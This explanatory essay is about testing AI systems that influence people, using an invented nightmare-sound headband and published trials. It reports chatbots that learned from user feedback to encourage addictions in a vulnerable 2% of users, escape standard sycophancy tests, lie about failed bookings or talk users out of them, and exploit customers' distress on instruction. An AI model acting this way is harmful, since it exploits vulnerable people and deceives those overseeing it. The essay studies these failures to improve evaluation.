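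In Kuta's trial, which chatbot did better depended on whom the analysis counted. In the main analysis, which kept people in their randomly assigned groups, depression fell more among ChatMind users than among ChatGPT users. Among those who completed the programme as intended, it fell more among ChatGPT users. Both differences were tiny. The second analysis compared two differently selected sets of people, because only 39% of the ChatMind group had completed all their sessions, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group. The paper's figures are also inconsistent. The text says that 28 of the 44 people in the ChatMind group answered the final survey, while a table lists 29 of them as drop-outs.

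Trials can avoid losing many participants. The Therabot trial lost only seven of 210, and about 95% of the people in the advice trial came back for the follow-up.

### People who get worse

A good average can hide people who got worse. The company needs a rule for recognising them, because everyone's score varies a little from one day to the next. A common one, which Jacobson and Truax published in 1991, divides the change in a person's score by the amount that measurement error alone would typically produce:

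$$RC = \frac{x_2 - x_1}{SD\sqrt{2(1-r)}}$$

Here $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the person's scores before and after, $SD$ is the standard deviation of scores before the trial, and $r$ is the reliability of the questionnaire. The change counts as reliable if $RC$ is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

The distress questionnaire in the invented trial has a standard deviation of 10 and a reliability of 0.8. The denominator is $10\sqrt{0.4}$, or about 6.3, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives a threshold of about 12.4 points. A sleeper whose distress rises from 60 to 70 may just have answered on a bad day, but one who goes from 60 to 73 counts as reliably worse. With a reliability of 0.9, the threshold would be about 8.8 points, so a more reliable questionnaire can detect smaller harms.

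Even if nobody's distress had changed, measurement error would push about 2.5% of people over the threshold in the wrong direction, or about four people in a group of 150. The three in the sham group are consistent with that, but the nine in the group that heard the real sounds are more than we would expect from error alone.

The difference of 4 points has an interval from −0.4 to 8.4. Because the interval includes zero, the company can't be sure that the real sounds made anyone worse. But it would be wrong to report that the trial found no harm, since the interval also allows for eight extra people in every hundred getting reliably worse. The company also has no final scores for the 12 people who left. If all of them had got worse, the total would be 21 instead of nine.

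An operator learns little from counting the people who get worse unless it also counts them in a comparison group. In the advice trial, about 6–8% of participants in every condition showed a reliable worsening of depression or anxiety, including the condition in which they only talked about hobbies. Someone who saw only the advice groups might have blamed the chatbot for every case in those groups.

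### Harms that nobody saw

Suppose that none of the 150 people given the real sounds came to severe harm, such as a suicide attempt. The trial could then rule out, with 95% confidence, only risks above about 2%. If each person has a probability $p$ of such harm, the chance of seeing no case among 150 people is $(1-p)^{150}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about 2%.

Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three. If none of $n$ people suffers severe harm, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$. For 150 people, that is 2%. If the company then sold the headband to 100,000 people, a 2% risk would mean 2,000 cases of severe harm. To rule out a risk above one in a thousand, the company would need to test about 3,000 people without a case.

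The rule applies to published trials too. Kuta reports no safety incidents among the 104 people in the two chatbot groups, which is compatible with a rate as high as almost 3%. That figure also assumes that the operator would have noticed every case. The invented company knows what happened to only 138 of its 150 sleepers, which raises the limit to about 2.2%. A month of use is also too short to reveal harms that take a year to develop.

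## Systems that learn to win approval

Once the invented company sells the headband, it will have far more data than its trial provided, because every customer sends it a rating each morning. The company may want to retrain the system on these ratings and then use them to check whether the retraining worked, but they would no longer be an independent check. Influencing the customers who give the ratings becomes one way for the system to improve its score.

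### How the nightmare system could go wrong

In the invented example, retraining is a loop with four steps:

1. Each night, the system slightly varies which sounds it plays, when and how loudly.
2. Each morning, the sleepers rate how distressing the night was.
3. Once a week, the company retrains the system to repeat more often whatever came before the best ratings.
4. The retrained system chooses the next week's sounds, and the loop starts again.

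Suppose that three choices have these average effects, both on a scale from 0 to 10:

| What the system plays | Distress in the dreams | Distress in the morning rating |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7 | 7 |
| Rehearsed sounds during REM sleep | 6 | 6 |
| A cheerful tune just before the alarm | 7 | 5 |

The rehearsed sounds make the dreams milder. The tune doesn't change the nightmares, but the sleeper wakes in a better mood and rates the night higher. Since the training uses only the morning rating, it favours the tune. If the rehearsed sounds occasionally wake people and spoil their mood, the system may drop them altogether. The company then concludes from the morning ratings that this is its best version yet.

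Before the retraining, a low rating usually followed a calmer night, so it was reasonable evidence that the night had been calmer. Retraining then selects for anything that lowers the rating, whether or not it makes the night calmer. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to become unreliable once people use it as a target. A system that plans further ahead could also make sleepers permanently less demanding, as in Carroll and colleagues' model of changing preferences.

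### A chatbot that exploited two users in a hundred

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave what appears to be the first detailed demonstration with chatbots in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that behaved well in nearly all their tests because of its earlier safety training. In each round of further training, the model replied to users played by another language model, which rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as if they had received a thumbs up, and the worst-rated sixteenth as if they had received a thumbs down. Training then made the model's replies more like those in the first group and less like those in the second.

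In the therapy setting, users described problems such as gambling, drinking or violence. At first, all of them rewarded the chatbot when it encouraged the habit, and within a few rounds it learned to do so. In one example, a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards wonders about taking medicine from work and selling it. The trained chatbot calls her plan "clever" and explains how to hide the missing stock.

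Not every real user would reward such advice, so the researchers reduced the share who did to 2%. Before each conversation, the chatbot received a short profile of the user. The profiles of the 2% implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, and the other profiles implied independence. The chatbot learned to give harmful encouragement to the 2% and suitable advice to everyone else, because this earned the highest ratings from both groups.

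Removing words like "gullible" from the profiles would not have solved the problem. In further tests, half the users were exploitable. When the profiles differed only in that exploitable users liked red and the others liked blue, the chatbot learned to target the exploitable users even faster. When the profiles didn't differ, it had to tell users apart during the conversation, and it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% of those with the others.

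Standard tests did not detect the change. The researchers gave the trained models two tests of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and one of toxic language. When 2% of users were exploitable, the model's scores did not differ from its scores before training. One of the sycophancy tests consists of quiz questions with an added remark such as "I think the answer is…", which gives the chatbot no sign that it is talking to a vulnerable person who wants permission to gamble.

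Two safeguards also fell short. The first mixed examples of safe behaviour into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This hardly reduced the harmful advice but improved scores on the standard tests, so an operator might have thought the model had become safer. The second used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before the chatbot learned from them. This often helped, but in the therapy setting the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that remained.

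The filter was also tested on a chatbot for booking travel and events, whose booking tool always failed. Without the filter, the chatbot learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded. With the filter, it stopped lying but began to talk users out of booking, for example by casting doubt on the weather at their destination. Users would soon have discovered the lie, but those talked out of booking may never suspect anything.

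Reading the model's stated reasons would have helped only partly. When the researchers had a trained therapy chatbot write out its reasoning before replying, the reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. It often also showed a willingness to manipulate or deceive the user, supposedly for the user's benefit, and in rare cases it included openly harmful motives. An attentive operator could have taken this as a warning, but the written reasoning may not reflect how the model arrives at a reply.

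### What simulated users can and can't show

Williams and colleagues wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, and they make no claim about how often it does. They simulated users by prompting, and they acknowledge that parts of the simulation were unrealistic. In one setting, users who followed bad advice always had a good experience, and in another the booking tool never worked. Another language model judged most of the harm. For milder problems such as overspending, it sometimes counted encouragement as harmful only if it had information showing that the user was gullible, so the exact rates of harm are uncertain.

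The 2% is also an assumption, and nobody knows what share of real users would reward harmful advice. But typical users don't have to behave like the simulated ones for the result to hold, because a small minority is enough. The same behaviour appeared in several sizes of Google's Gemma-2 models.

No independent group seems to have repeated the therapy experiment, and doing so with real people would be unethical if it meant encouraging their addictions. Other studies support parts of the result. Williams and colleagues cite one by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real people who were evaluating their answers to factual and coding questions, though the stakes were lower than in therapy.

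Newer evidence also shows that chatbots can use a person's weakness against them. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) secretly instructed 15 models to steer customers towards an option the model would not otherwise have recommended. In one case, an airline passenger who was short of money asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Once instructed, a model that had always recommended the refund cited the passenger's money worries as a reason to take the voucher. Fourteen of the models promoted the option they were told to, and 12 used customers' distress or lack of money to do so. The exception, GPT-6.1-sol, promoted it in at most 2.1% of replies.

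These models were following an instruction to pursue their goal, so the study shows that they can exploit a weakness but doesn't show that user feedback teaches them to. The customers' messages were also artificial. Jiang and colleagues describe an experiment by Sabour and colleagues with real people, in which AI advisers with a hidden goal raised participants' odds of choosing the worse option five- to eightfold. Participants still rated these advisers as helpful.

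### Hearts on Meta's chatbot

Meta has trained a chatbot on real users' reactions and tested the result on real users. In its app, people can mark a reply with a heart, which they do for about one reply in a thousand. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to predict which replies would get a heart. They then used its predictions as a reward for the chatbot, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, and compared three versions with at least a million user prompts each:

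| Weight on hearts in training | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Training on hearts made the chatbot say "bye" more often, because users tend to give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. In the training data, replies with "bye" were twice as likely to get a heart. Saying goodbye doesn't make a conversation good, but the training rewarded it anyway. The most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye in reply after reply when a user's message made no sense. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

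The number of hearts increased most in role play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship, where people have the most reason to want warmth. Operators of companion chatbots should therefore expect their users to respond strongly to this kind of training. But the trial doesn't show that anybody was worse off. The helpfulness score came from a model trained on experts' preferences, and the researchers didn't follow up on users' lives or check whether the chatbot treated vulnerable people differently.

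Han and colleagues also propose using the predicted hearts to help decide which new versions to release. They base this on ten earlier versions, where the prediction had a correlation of 0.95 with the real change in hearts. But none of those versions had learned directly from the prediction. A chatbot that does learn from it may score highly only because it has learned what raises the prediction, rather than what earns real hearts. Even a perfect prediction of hearts would not measure whether people are better off. Han and colleagues warn against using the score without separate checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

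### The update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

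The update added an extra reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. Before the launch, OpenAI tried the new version on a small number of users and looked at their ratings, their choices between versions and how they used the product. These measures, which included the same kind of rating OpenAI had used in training, showed that people liked the model.

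OpenAI's other automated tests also looked good, but none of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI trusted the favourable numbers over their impression and completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving, so it changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

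OpenAI calls this explanation an early assessment. It had also changed how the model used memory and recent information, and it published no experiment that separates the effects of these changes. So the case doesn't prove that the thumbs feedback caused the sycophancy, but it shows that favourable ratings didn't reveal it. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before release and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when metrics are good.

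### How many people a test needs to include

If only 2% of users are susceptible, a small test may not include any of them. The chance that a random panel of $n$ people contains none is $0.98^n$. For a panel of 50, this is about 0.36, so more than a third of such panels would have no susceptible member. To have a 95% chance of including at least one, the operator needs

$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.98} \approx 148.3$$

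or 149 people. The 150 sleepers who heard the real sounds in the invented trial would be just enough.

The company can include a susceptible person in its test and still miss the harm. She is susceptible because she rewards what the system does to her, so she may be among its most satisfied users. If her distress is 3 points higher by the end, the average of 149 people rises by only 0.02. If the company has a one-in-four chance of noticing that a susceptible sleeper is worse off, it needs 598 people instead of 149 for a 95% chance of noticing at least one.

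Even when the company notices that someone got worse, the system may not be the cause, since 2% of the sham group in the invented trial also got reliably worse. If the system harms another 2%, the total among its users is 4%. By the formula for comparing two proportions, the company would need about 1,140 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 2% and 4%.

Deliberately recruiting vulnerable people reduces the number of people a test needs. If the company finds a population in which 20% are susceptible, testing 14 people from it gives a 95% chance of including at least one who is. If 2% of this population would get worse anyway and the system harms another 20%, a comparison with about 38 people in each group can reveal the difference. The company could look for people who live alone, are in a crisis or tend to follow advice without question. But the red and blue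 profiles show that a system can also target people by a trait that nobody would think to sample for.

Such a test could also harm vulnerable people the most. Some researchers avoid this risk by simulating the user, as *CogManip* (2026) does in its tests of psychological manipulation. The invented company could start with simulated sleepers whose profiles and ratings differ in only one respect and check whether the system treats them differently. It could then invite a few vulnerable volunteers and have a clinician monitor their sleep, with the power to stop the test.

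### Measures that the system has never learned from

The nightmare company's held-out measures could be the dream reports from early-night awakenings, the headband's count of awakenings and the scores that sleepers give their goals after the washout. If the morning ratings keep improving while these measures stay the same, the system has probably learned to improve only the ratings.

The held-out measure also has to be one the same trick can't improve. A second questionnaire about the night, given five minutes after the first, would still reflect the cheerful tune. For a chatbot, the operator could look at what people do instead of how they rate the conversation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) does this in experiments on public policy, finance and health, in which participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India made decisions with real stakes.

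A measure can lose its independence even if training never uses it. Suppose the company builds 20 versions of its system, tests each on 50 sleepers and sells the one that serves the most people. If every version really serves 50%, the best one will still seem to serve about 63%, on average, because of luck. This apparent 13-point gain is almost as large as the 14-point benefit in the invented trial. The company therefore needs to test the winner on a new group of sleepers, and an outside organisation should keep the results from the developers until they have chosen.

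### Evaluators who don't work for the developer

An outside evaluator has less reason than the developer to believe good news. OpenAI's testers noticed something, but the company launched anyway, so an evaluator also needs the right to publish a warning or delay the launch. The operator should agree to this before anyone knows the results, and the evaluator's fee must not depend on them.

But independence doesn't make harm easier to see. Jiang and colleagues tested whether an outsider could recognise replies that exploited a customer's weakness. Half of the replies did so, which means guessing would be right 50% of the time. General-purpose AI judges were right at most 62% of the time on average, and models trained for the task reached 79%. The trained models did worse with kinds of vulnerability that had not appeared in their training.

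Williams and colleagues point out that a test can miss targeted behaviour unless it uses the kinds of conversation the model was trained on, which usually only the developer has. With the sleepers' permission, the invented company should therefore give evaluators records of what the system played to each sleeper, with names removed. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test, so evaluators should examine ordinary use.

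### Ratings given later

If people gave their ratings in the evening or a month later, the cheerful tune would lose its advantage, because the good mood would have worn off. After its failed update, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In *RLHS* (2025), people give feedback only after seeing a simulation of what the advice leads to. The paper argues mathematically that such hindsight generally makes training fit people's interests better. In the booking example, a user who learns that no ticket exists will no longer reward the chatbot for saying there is one.

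But the simulation can be wrong. With a real delay, the company would have to wait a month to learn anything, many people would not reply, and it would be hard to tell which of several hundred sounds had made the difference. Han and colleagues also report that signals from long after a conversation, such as whether users come back, are harder to predict.

Like the washout, a later rating can't correct for a lasting change in the person. Training on late ratings might even strengthen the incentive to change people permanently, because only lasting changes would still raise the rating. Williams and colleagues tried training over up to ten steps of conversation and found no significant increase in harm, but their training was unstable at that length. They expect manipulation to become more effective as such methods improve.

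### A limit on how far the system may change people

Instead of trying to find a rating that no system can influence, an operator could limit the influence itself. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose a constraint of this kind, which they call bounded influence. It compares people's preferences under the system's policy $\pi$ with those under a baseline policy $\pi_0$:

$$\Delta_\theta(t;\pi,\pi_0) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)$$

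Here $\theta_t$ is the person's preferences at time $t$, $\mathbb{E}$ is the expected value under each policy, and $d$ is a measure of the distance between them. The system may operate only if

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\Delta_\theta(t;\pi,\pi_0) \leq B \quad\text{and}\quad \Delta_\theta(t;\pi,\pi_0) \leq \delta_{\max}\ \text{ for all } t$$

The first condition gives the system a total budget for influence, $B$. The second limits the gap at any one time.

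The nightmare company could apply this to the standard by which sleepers judge a bad night. Every week, they rate the same description of a stranger's night from 0 to 10. Suppose the company allows a gap of at most 0.5 in any week and a total of 1.5. There is no gap before the first night, and the averages then develop as follows:

| Average rating of the stranger's night | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Total gap |
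|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleepers with the headband | 6.8 | 6.5 | 6.1 | 5.9 | |
| Baseline: people without treatment | 6.9 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 6.7 | 1.9 |
| Baseline: patients of a human therapist | 6.7 | 6.3 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 0.6 |

The system breaks both limits when compared with no treatment but stays well within them when compared with a therapist, although its effect on the sleepers is the same in both cases. Kanwal and Tran recognise that the right baseline depends on the situation, and suggest a human tutor as the baseline for education. They also warn against using no intervention as the baseline when people are already on a harmful path, such as addiction, because a strict limit would then stop the system from helping them change.

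The constraint is a proposal without data, and it leaves open how to measure preferences or set the limits. Kanwal and Tran describe the second condition as a limit on speed, but it limits the size of the gap, so a system could open the full permitted gap in one night. A small lasting change also counts again every week, so $B$ must be set to suit the length of the trial.

The company can estimate the expected values only by averaging over groups of people, which hides the kind of targeting that Williams and colleagues found. If the system shifts the standards of 2% of sleepers by 5 points and leaves everyone else's unchanged, the average moves by only 0.1 points, far below the weekly limit. The company would also have to check whether large individual changes are more common among people using the headband than in the baseline group.

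## Deciding whether to use, restrict or withdraw the system

A limit on influence can show the invented company that its headband is changing some sleepers too much. The company then has to decide which sleepers the system should keep acting on, and whether to sell the headband to anyone else.

### When a person's verdict and the other evidence disagree

The company compares each sleeper's verdict after the washout and disclosure with its other evidence, such as the score for her own goal, the distress questionnaire and the headband's record. It has to define "better" and "worse" in advance. In the invented trial, a sleeper is better if she has reached her goal. She is worse if her distress has reliably increased or if she sleeps too badly to drive safely. If she meets both definitions, the company treats her as worse because the harm may need attention soon.

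| Her verdict and the other evidence | What the company does | Why |
|---|---|---|
| She approves and is better | Lets her continue if she wants to, and interviews her again after six months | The evidence agrees, but a slow harm may not have appeared yet |
| She approves but is worse | Holds back further use, shows her the record and asks an independent clinician to talk to her | She may value something nobody measured, or the system may have taught her to approve |
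| She objects though she is better | Stops, and asks why if she is willing to say | An improvement doesn't entitle the company to act on her against her will |
| She objects and is worse | Stops, arranges care and checks other people who heard similar sounds | There is no reason to continue, and others may have the same problem without reporting it |

Under the endorsement criterion, the system serves only people in the first row, and only if it crossed none of their limits. Someone who is neither better nor worse may keep using the system if she likes, but the company should tell her that it can find no benefit.

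The second row is the hardest to judge. One sleeper's distress may rise from 60 to 73 because she has begun to dream of her dead brother, and she may want those dreams. Another may approve because a month with the system has lowered her standards. Howard's test helps distinguish the two, since the first sleeper can give a reason for her approval that doesn't depend on the treatment. But people can invent good reasons, so the clinician shouldn't rely on the stated reason alone.

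### Why a refusal should be final

If a sleeper wants to stop, the company should stop, even if her nightmares have almost disappeared. People can usually say reliably whether they want something to end, and stopping by mistake does less harm than continuing by mistake. If she stops using a system that was helping her, she loses a benefit but can return to it next month. If the company continues against her will, she loses control over what happens in her own mind. A company with the power to overrule refusals would also be tempted to use it, because it loses a customer with each refusal.

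However, a refusal can be a mistake or even a symptom of illness. A depressed person may give up because she believes nothing can help her, and someone who uses sleep sounds may blame them for a week of bad nights that a fever caused. The company can tell the person once what its records show and then leave the decision to them.

The objection that stopping can be dangerous is harder to answer. The Parkinson's patient couldn't leave his bed without stimulation, and a companion chatbot that disappears overnight might leave a suicidal user with nobody to talk to. When someone refuses, the operator should still end the intervention, but has to arrange other help at the same time. Doctors may sometimes treat people against their will if they can't decide for themselves, under laws that limit this power, but a company that sells headbands has no such authority.

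### When to override approval

Users' approval shouldn't be final in the way their refusal is, because a system can learn to produce approval. The exploitable users in Williams and colleagues' simulation rewarded a chatbot for encouraging their addictions. If approval were enough, an operator could keep a harmful system on the market for as long as the people it harmed were content. Overriding approval is also less intrusive than overriding refusal, because the company only withholds its product rather than acting on someone's mind without permission.

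Critics can fairly call this paternalism. Adults are free to take up mountaineering despite the danger, and a sleeper may think dreams she enjoys are worth losing some sleep. Withdrawing a system can also hurt people who have grown attached to it. The company might claim to be protecting customers when it wants to drop those who cost the most to support.

Because of these objections, the company should override the sleeper's approval only for serious harms that it listed before the trial. For milder harms, it should inform her and let her choose. If she wants to accept more than the agreed two extra awakenings a night, she can raise her limit after some time without the headband. Even when the harm looks serious, someone with no stake in the decision should check the evidence, and the sleeper should be able to dispute it, for example by pointing out that her distress rose because her father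 died that week.

### Why an average gain is not enough

If 94 of 100 people improve by 8 points on a distress questionnaire and the other six get worse by 20, the average improvement is still 6.3 points. That average would make the system look good, but the gains of the 94 don't help the six who got worse.

The company has to look at who is harmed and how, because a rule that nobody may get worse would forbid almost every treatment. A risk is easier to justify if the harm is mild and reversible, no safer treatment works as well, and people knew about the risk when they accepted it. If the six have something in common, such as living alone, the company can stop offering them the headband. If the system has learnt to treat those six differently because they give good ratings anyway, the company should withdraw it, however large the average gain. The harm would then come from what the company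 trained the system to do, and further training could make it worse.

### Setting thresholds before the results

A company that has spent two years developing a headband will find almost any result encouraging. Before it sees any results, it should therefore write down which ones would lead it to use, restrict or withdraw the headband, and give a dated copy to an outside organisation.

The invented company could ask people with nightmares who aren't in its trial, including some who gave up on earlier treatments. Out of every 100 people, how many more would the headband have to serve to be worth a month of wearing it? How many more could get worse before they would want it off the market? Suppose the middle answers are 10 and 3. The company then adopts these rules for its first trial:

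| Decision | Extra people served per 100 | Extra people reliably worse per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Offer it widely | At least 10, with the whole 95% interval above 0 | Whole interval below 3 |
| Limit it and test further | The same | Interval includes 3 |
| Withdraw it | Fewer than 10, or an interval that includes 0 | Or: whole interval above 3, whatever the benefit |

Severe harm needs its own rule. A suicide attempt, for example, should pause the trial until independent clinicians have investigated it.

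ACCESS, a payment scheme in the United States, also fixes its thresholds in advance. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs it for people insured by Medicare, the public health insurance mainly for older Americans. According to CMS's *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets*, organisations that treat depression or anxiety can receive up to 180 dollars per patient in the first year. A patient who starts with at least 10 points on the PHQ-9 has to improve by 5, and one who starts with at least 10 on the GAD-7, an anxiety questionnaire, has to improve by 4. An organisation can earn the full amount if half of its patients meet all their targets. Patients who drop out count as failures, so the organisation gains nothing by losing touch with people who are doing badly.

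But these targets don't involve a comparison group. Some patients may well meet them without treatment, as the improvement among people on Therabot's waiting list suggests. The payment formula also doesn't distinguish between a patient who misses the target by one point and one who gets much worse. Organisations can report a success up to six months before the year ends, and a later relapse doesn't cancel it.

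### The verdict on the invented trial

In the invented trial, the gain of 14 people per 100 on the endorsement criterion meets the threshold for benefit. But the interval for the 4 extra people per 100 who got reliably worse includes 3, so the company may offer the headband only to a limited number of people while it runs a larger study.

The estimate of 4 is already above the limit, and the company could reasonably have chosen a stricter rule that required withdrawal at such an estimate. It chose not to because a trial with 150 people per group can easily produce a difference of this size by chance, and withdrawal would take a probable benefit away from others. The company must not choose between the two rules now that it has seen the result.

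Both groups in the first trial heard sounds at night, so comparing them would not reveal any harm from the sounds themselves, such as broken sleep. For the larger study, the company therefore recruits 2,000 new people. All of them rehearse their dreams and wear the headband, but the headband stays silent at night for a random half.

This time, uncertainty counts against the system. The company may sell the headband widely only if the whole interval for harm is below 3. Two possible results show the difference:

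| Reliably worse with sounds | Reliably worse with a silent headband | Difference per 100 (95% interval) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 of 1,000 | 20 of 1,000 | 1 (−0.4 to 2.4) | Offer it widely, if the benefit holds up |
| 60 of 1,000 | 20 of 1,000 | 4 (2.3 to 5.7) | Withdraw it |

The second row has the same percentages as the first trial, but they come from more people, which makes the evidence strong enough to reverse the decision to allow limited use. The company would also withdraw the sounds if they served hardly more people than a silent headband, because sleepers could get about the same benefit from the rehearsal alone.

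Missing answers could ruin this study. If 8% of the people who hear the sounds leave early, as in the first trial, the company won't know what happened to 80 of them, and the two groups in the first row differ by only ten people. The company therefore needs everyone to agree in advance to a short phone call if they leave early.

Until the study is over, the company admits only adults who do not have post-traumatic stress and whose doctor knows they are taking part. It tells participants how many people in each group of the first trial got reliably worse. It stops retraining the system on morning ratings, because otherwise it would be testing a different system every week.

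### After release

The company should widen access in stages. It could start with 100 people in each group of the larger study, then expand to 300 and finally to all 1,000, with an independent committee reviewing the harms before each expansion. Checking results repeatedly makes a false alarm more likely. That risk is acceptable when deciding whether to pause, but the company should base any claim of safety on the complete results.

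People who use the headband for a year may develop problems that don't appear in the first month, so the company needs to repeat the interviews. If it interviews 500 randomly chosen customers, including people who have stopped using the headband, it can estimate the share who still endorse the system to within about 4 percentage points. If 2% of customers are susceptible, the sample would include only about ten of them, so the company should also contact everyone whose headband shows that they are sleeping much worse, if they have agreed to this.

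Stopping has to be easy. A sleeper can take off the headband or press a button, and the app must not discourage her from stopping. A user who is ending a long relationship with a companion chatbot may prefer to cut down gradually and keep a copy of the conversations.

Undoing a system's effects is harder than withdrawing it. The operator can delete a person's profile, tell a user which of a chatbot's claims were false and pay for treatment, but it can't restore a friendship that someone ended on a chatbot's advice or make a sleeper forget a dream. The operator needs stronger evidence before risking effects that are hard to undo.

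Complaints should go to people who don't have sales targets, and the independent committee should see every complaint. Partners and relatives also need a way to complain. If one person complains that a sound revived a bad memory, that is a reason to check everyone else who hears it. A lack of complaints proves little, because people are unlikely to complain about a system that has taught them to approve of it.

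### Which updates need a new test

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, discussed generative AI for mental health with an advisory committee in November 2025. The *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records a question about how often systems that keep changing need revalidation. Miguel Amador of the company Complear Health wanted independent bodies to take part in the monitoring. Nicholas Jacobson, whose team developed Therabot, thought developers should test continuously while the FDA audits how they do it. Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen wanted the problem of changing behaviour addressed before approval. The committee didn't settle on an interval.

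A fixed interval would be a poor guide anyway, since a system can change completely in a week or not at all in a year. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists the underlying model, prompts, guardrails and user interface among the parts whose changes can alter a device. The invented company could match its tests to the change:

| Change | What the company does before release |
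|---|---|
| New colours in the app | Ordinary software checks |
| New rules for timing or volume | Tests on simulated sleepers, then a small randomised comparison using held-out measures |
| Retraining on ratings, a different reward or a new underlying model | A new randomised trial with the endorsement criterion |
| New intended people, such as teenagers | A new criterion and new thresholds, then a new trial |

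Even the second kind of change deserves suspicion. OpenAI's withdrawn update shows that a new reward signal can pass the usual checks and still go wrong, and a change that seems small to engineers may have a larger effect on users. One easy precaution is to run a new version without letting it affect anyone. National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* mentions this as one way to test medical AI. The new version of the nightmare system could choose sounds for a few weeks without playing them. If it started choosing a cheerful tune before every alarm, the company could find out before any sleeper heard it.

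Many operators build on another company's model, which may change without their knowledge. They need a contract that guarantees notice of changes and lets them keep using the old version until they have tested the new one.

### What regulators ask for in late 2026

None of the rules and schemes below requires an operator to show that people endorse how a system changed them. Some require evidence that the system is safe or reduces symptoms, and others regulate the method or the provider without requiring a trial.

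The FDA's committee considered a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with major depression who aren't in therapy. Its members wanted trials that compared the chatbot with something better than a waiting list, and evidence about patients' daily lives as well as their PHQ-9 scores. They also wanted to know how often the chatbot misses an emergency, and suggested starting under a clinician's supervision. They wanted developers to watch for changes in performance and for overuse after release. They thought versions sold without a prescription would be much riskier, especially any that would diagnose people on their own.

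Committee members asked for patient-reported measures, and the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) adds that the field needs new measures alongside existing ones. A developer could therefore include questions about endorsement, but the committee only gave advice and did not recommend requiring them.

In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices of all kinds. The agency's page for it, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, makes clear that it is neither draft nor final guidance. The FDA accepted comments until 19 October, and Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, reports that it received hundreds. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary, expects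 that formal policy could take months or years. As of 29 September, none of the 1,614 authorisations on the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices was for a generative AI product for a mental-health condition, according to Moen (2026), in *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?*

The FDA proposes to judge risk by what the software does, from giving information to acting on its own, and by how bad the consequences of a wrong output would be. It also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. That exchange makes sense when users or doctors will notice the errors, but it is riskier for a system that acts on people's judgement, because the people it harms may be satisfied with it.

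The FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, which is linked to ACCESS, already lets companies use unauthorised devices for certain conditions, including depression and anxiety, in clinician-supervised treatment. The FDA asks manufacturers for performance goals, a statistical plan and regular reports of harms, and expects them to apply for authorisation later. In return, it may agree not to enforce some of its rules, possibly including those on informed consent and ethics boards. Other laws may still require consent, but relaxing these rules is questionable for a device that acts on someone's mind.

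In July 2026, the FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) named a glucose-monitoring programme as the first participant. In August, Limbic announced that the FDA had also selected its service, in which an AI conducts therapy sessions by phone under clinicians' supervision. If Limbic's patients are part of ACCESS, they will answer one question about how much they have changed overall since treatment began, from "very much improved" to "very much worse". CMS requires an answer, but payment doesn't depend on what the patient says. The question covers only the result, so a patient can't use it to report that she resents how the AI treated her.

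The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative systems since February 2025. Article 5 applies to techniques that people can't consciously perceive or that are purposefully manipulative or deceptive. To fall under the ban, a technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The operator doesn't have to intend this result, which matters for systems that learn from ratings because they may learn to manipulate people without anyone intending it.

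The ban doesn't require operators to run a trial or ask users for their verdict. A headband that gradually made sleepers content with less would probably be legal unless someone could prove both a distorted decision and significant harm. The Act's preamble says the ban should not affect lawful psychological treatment that follows medical standards, for example on explicit consent. Unlike endorsement, this consent comes before the treatment.

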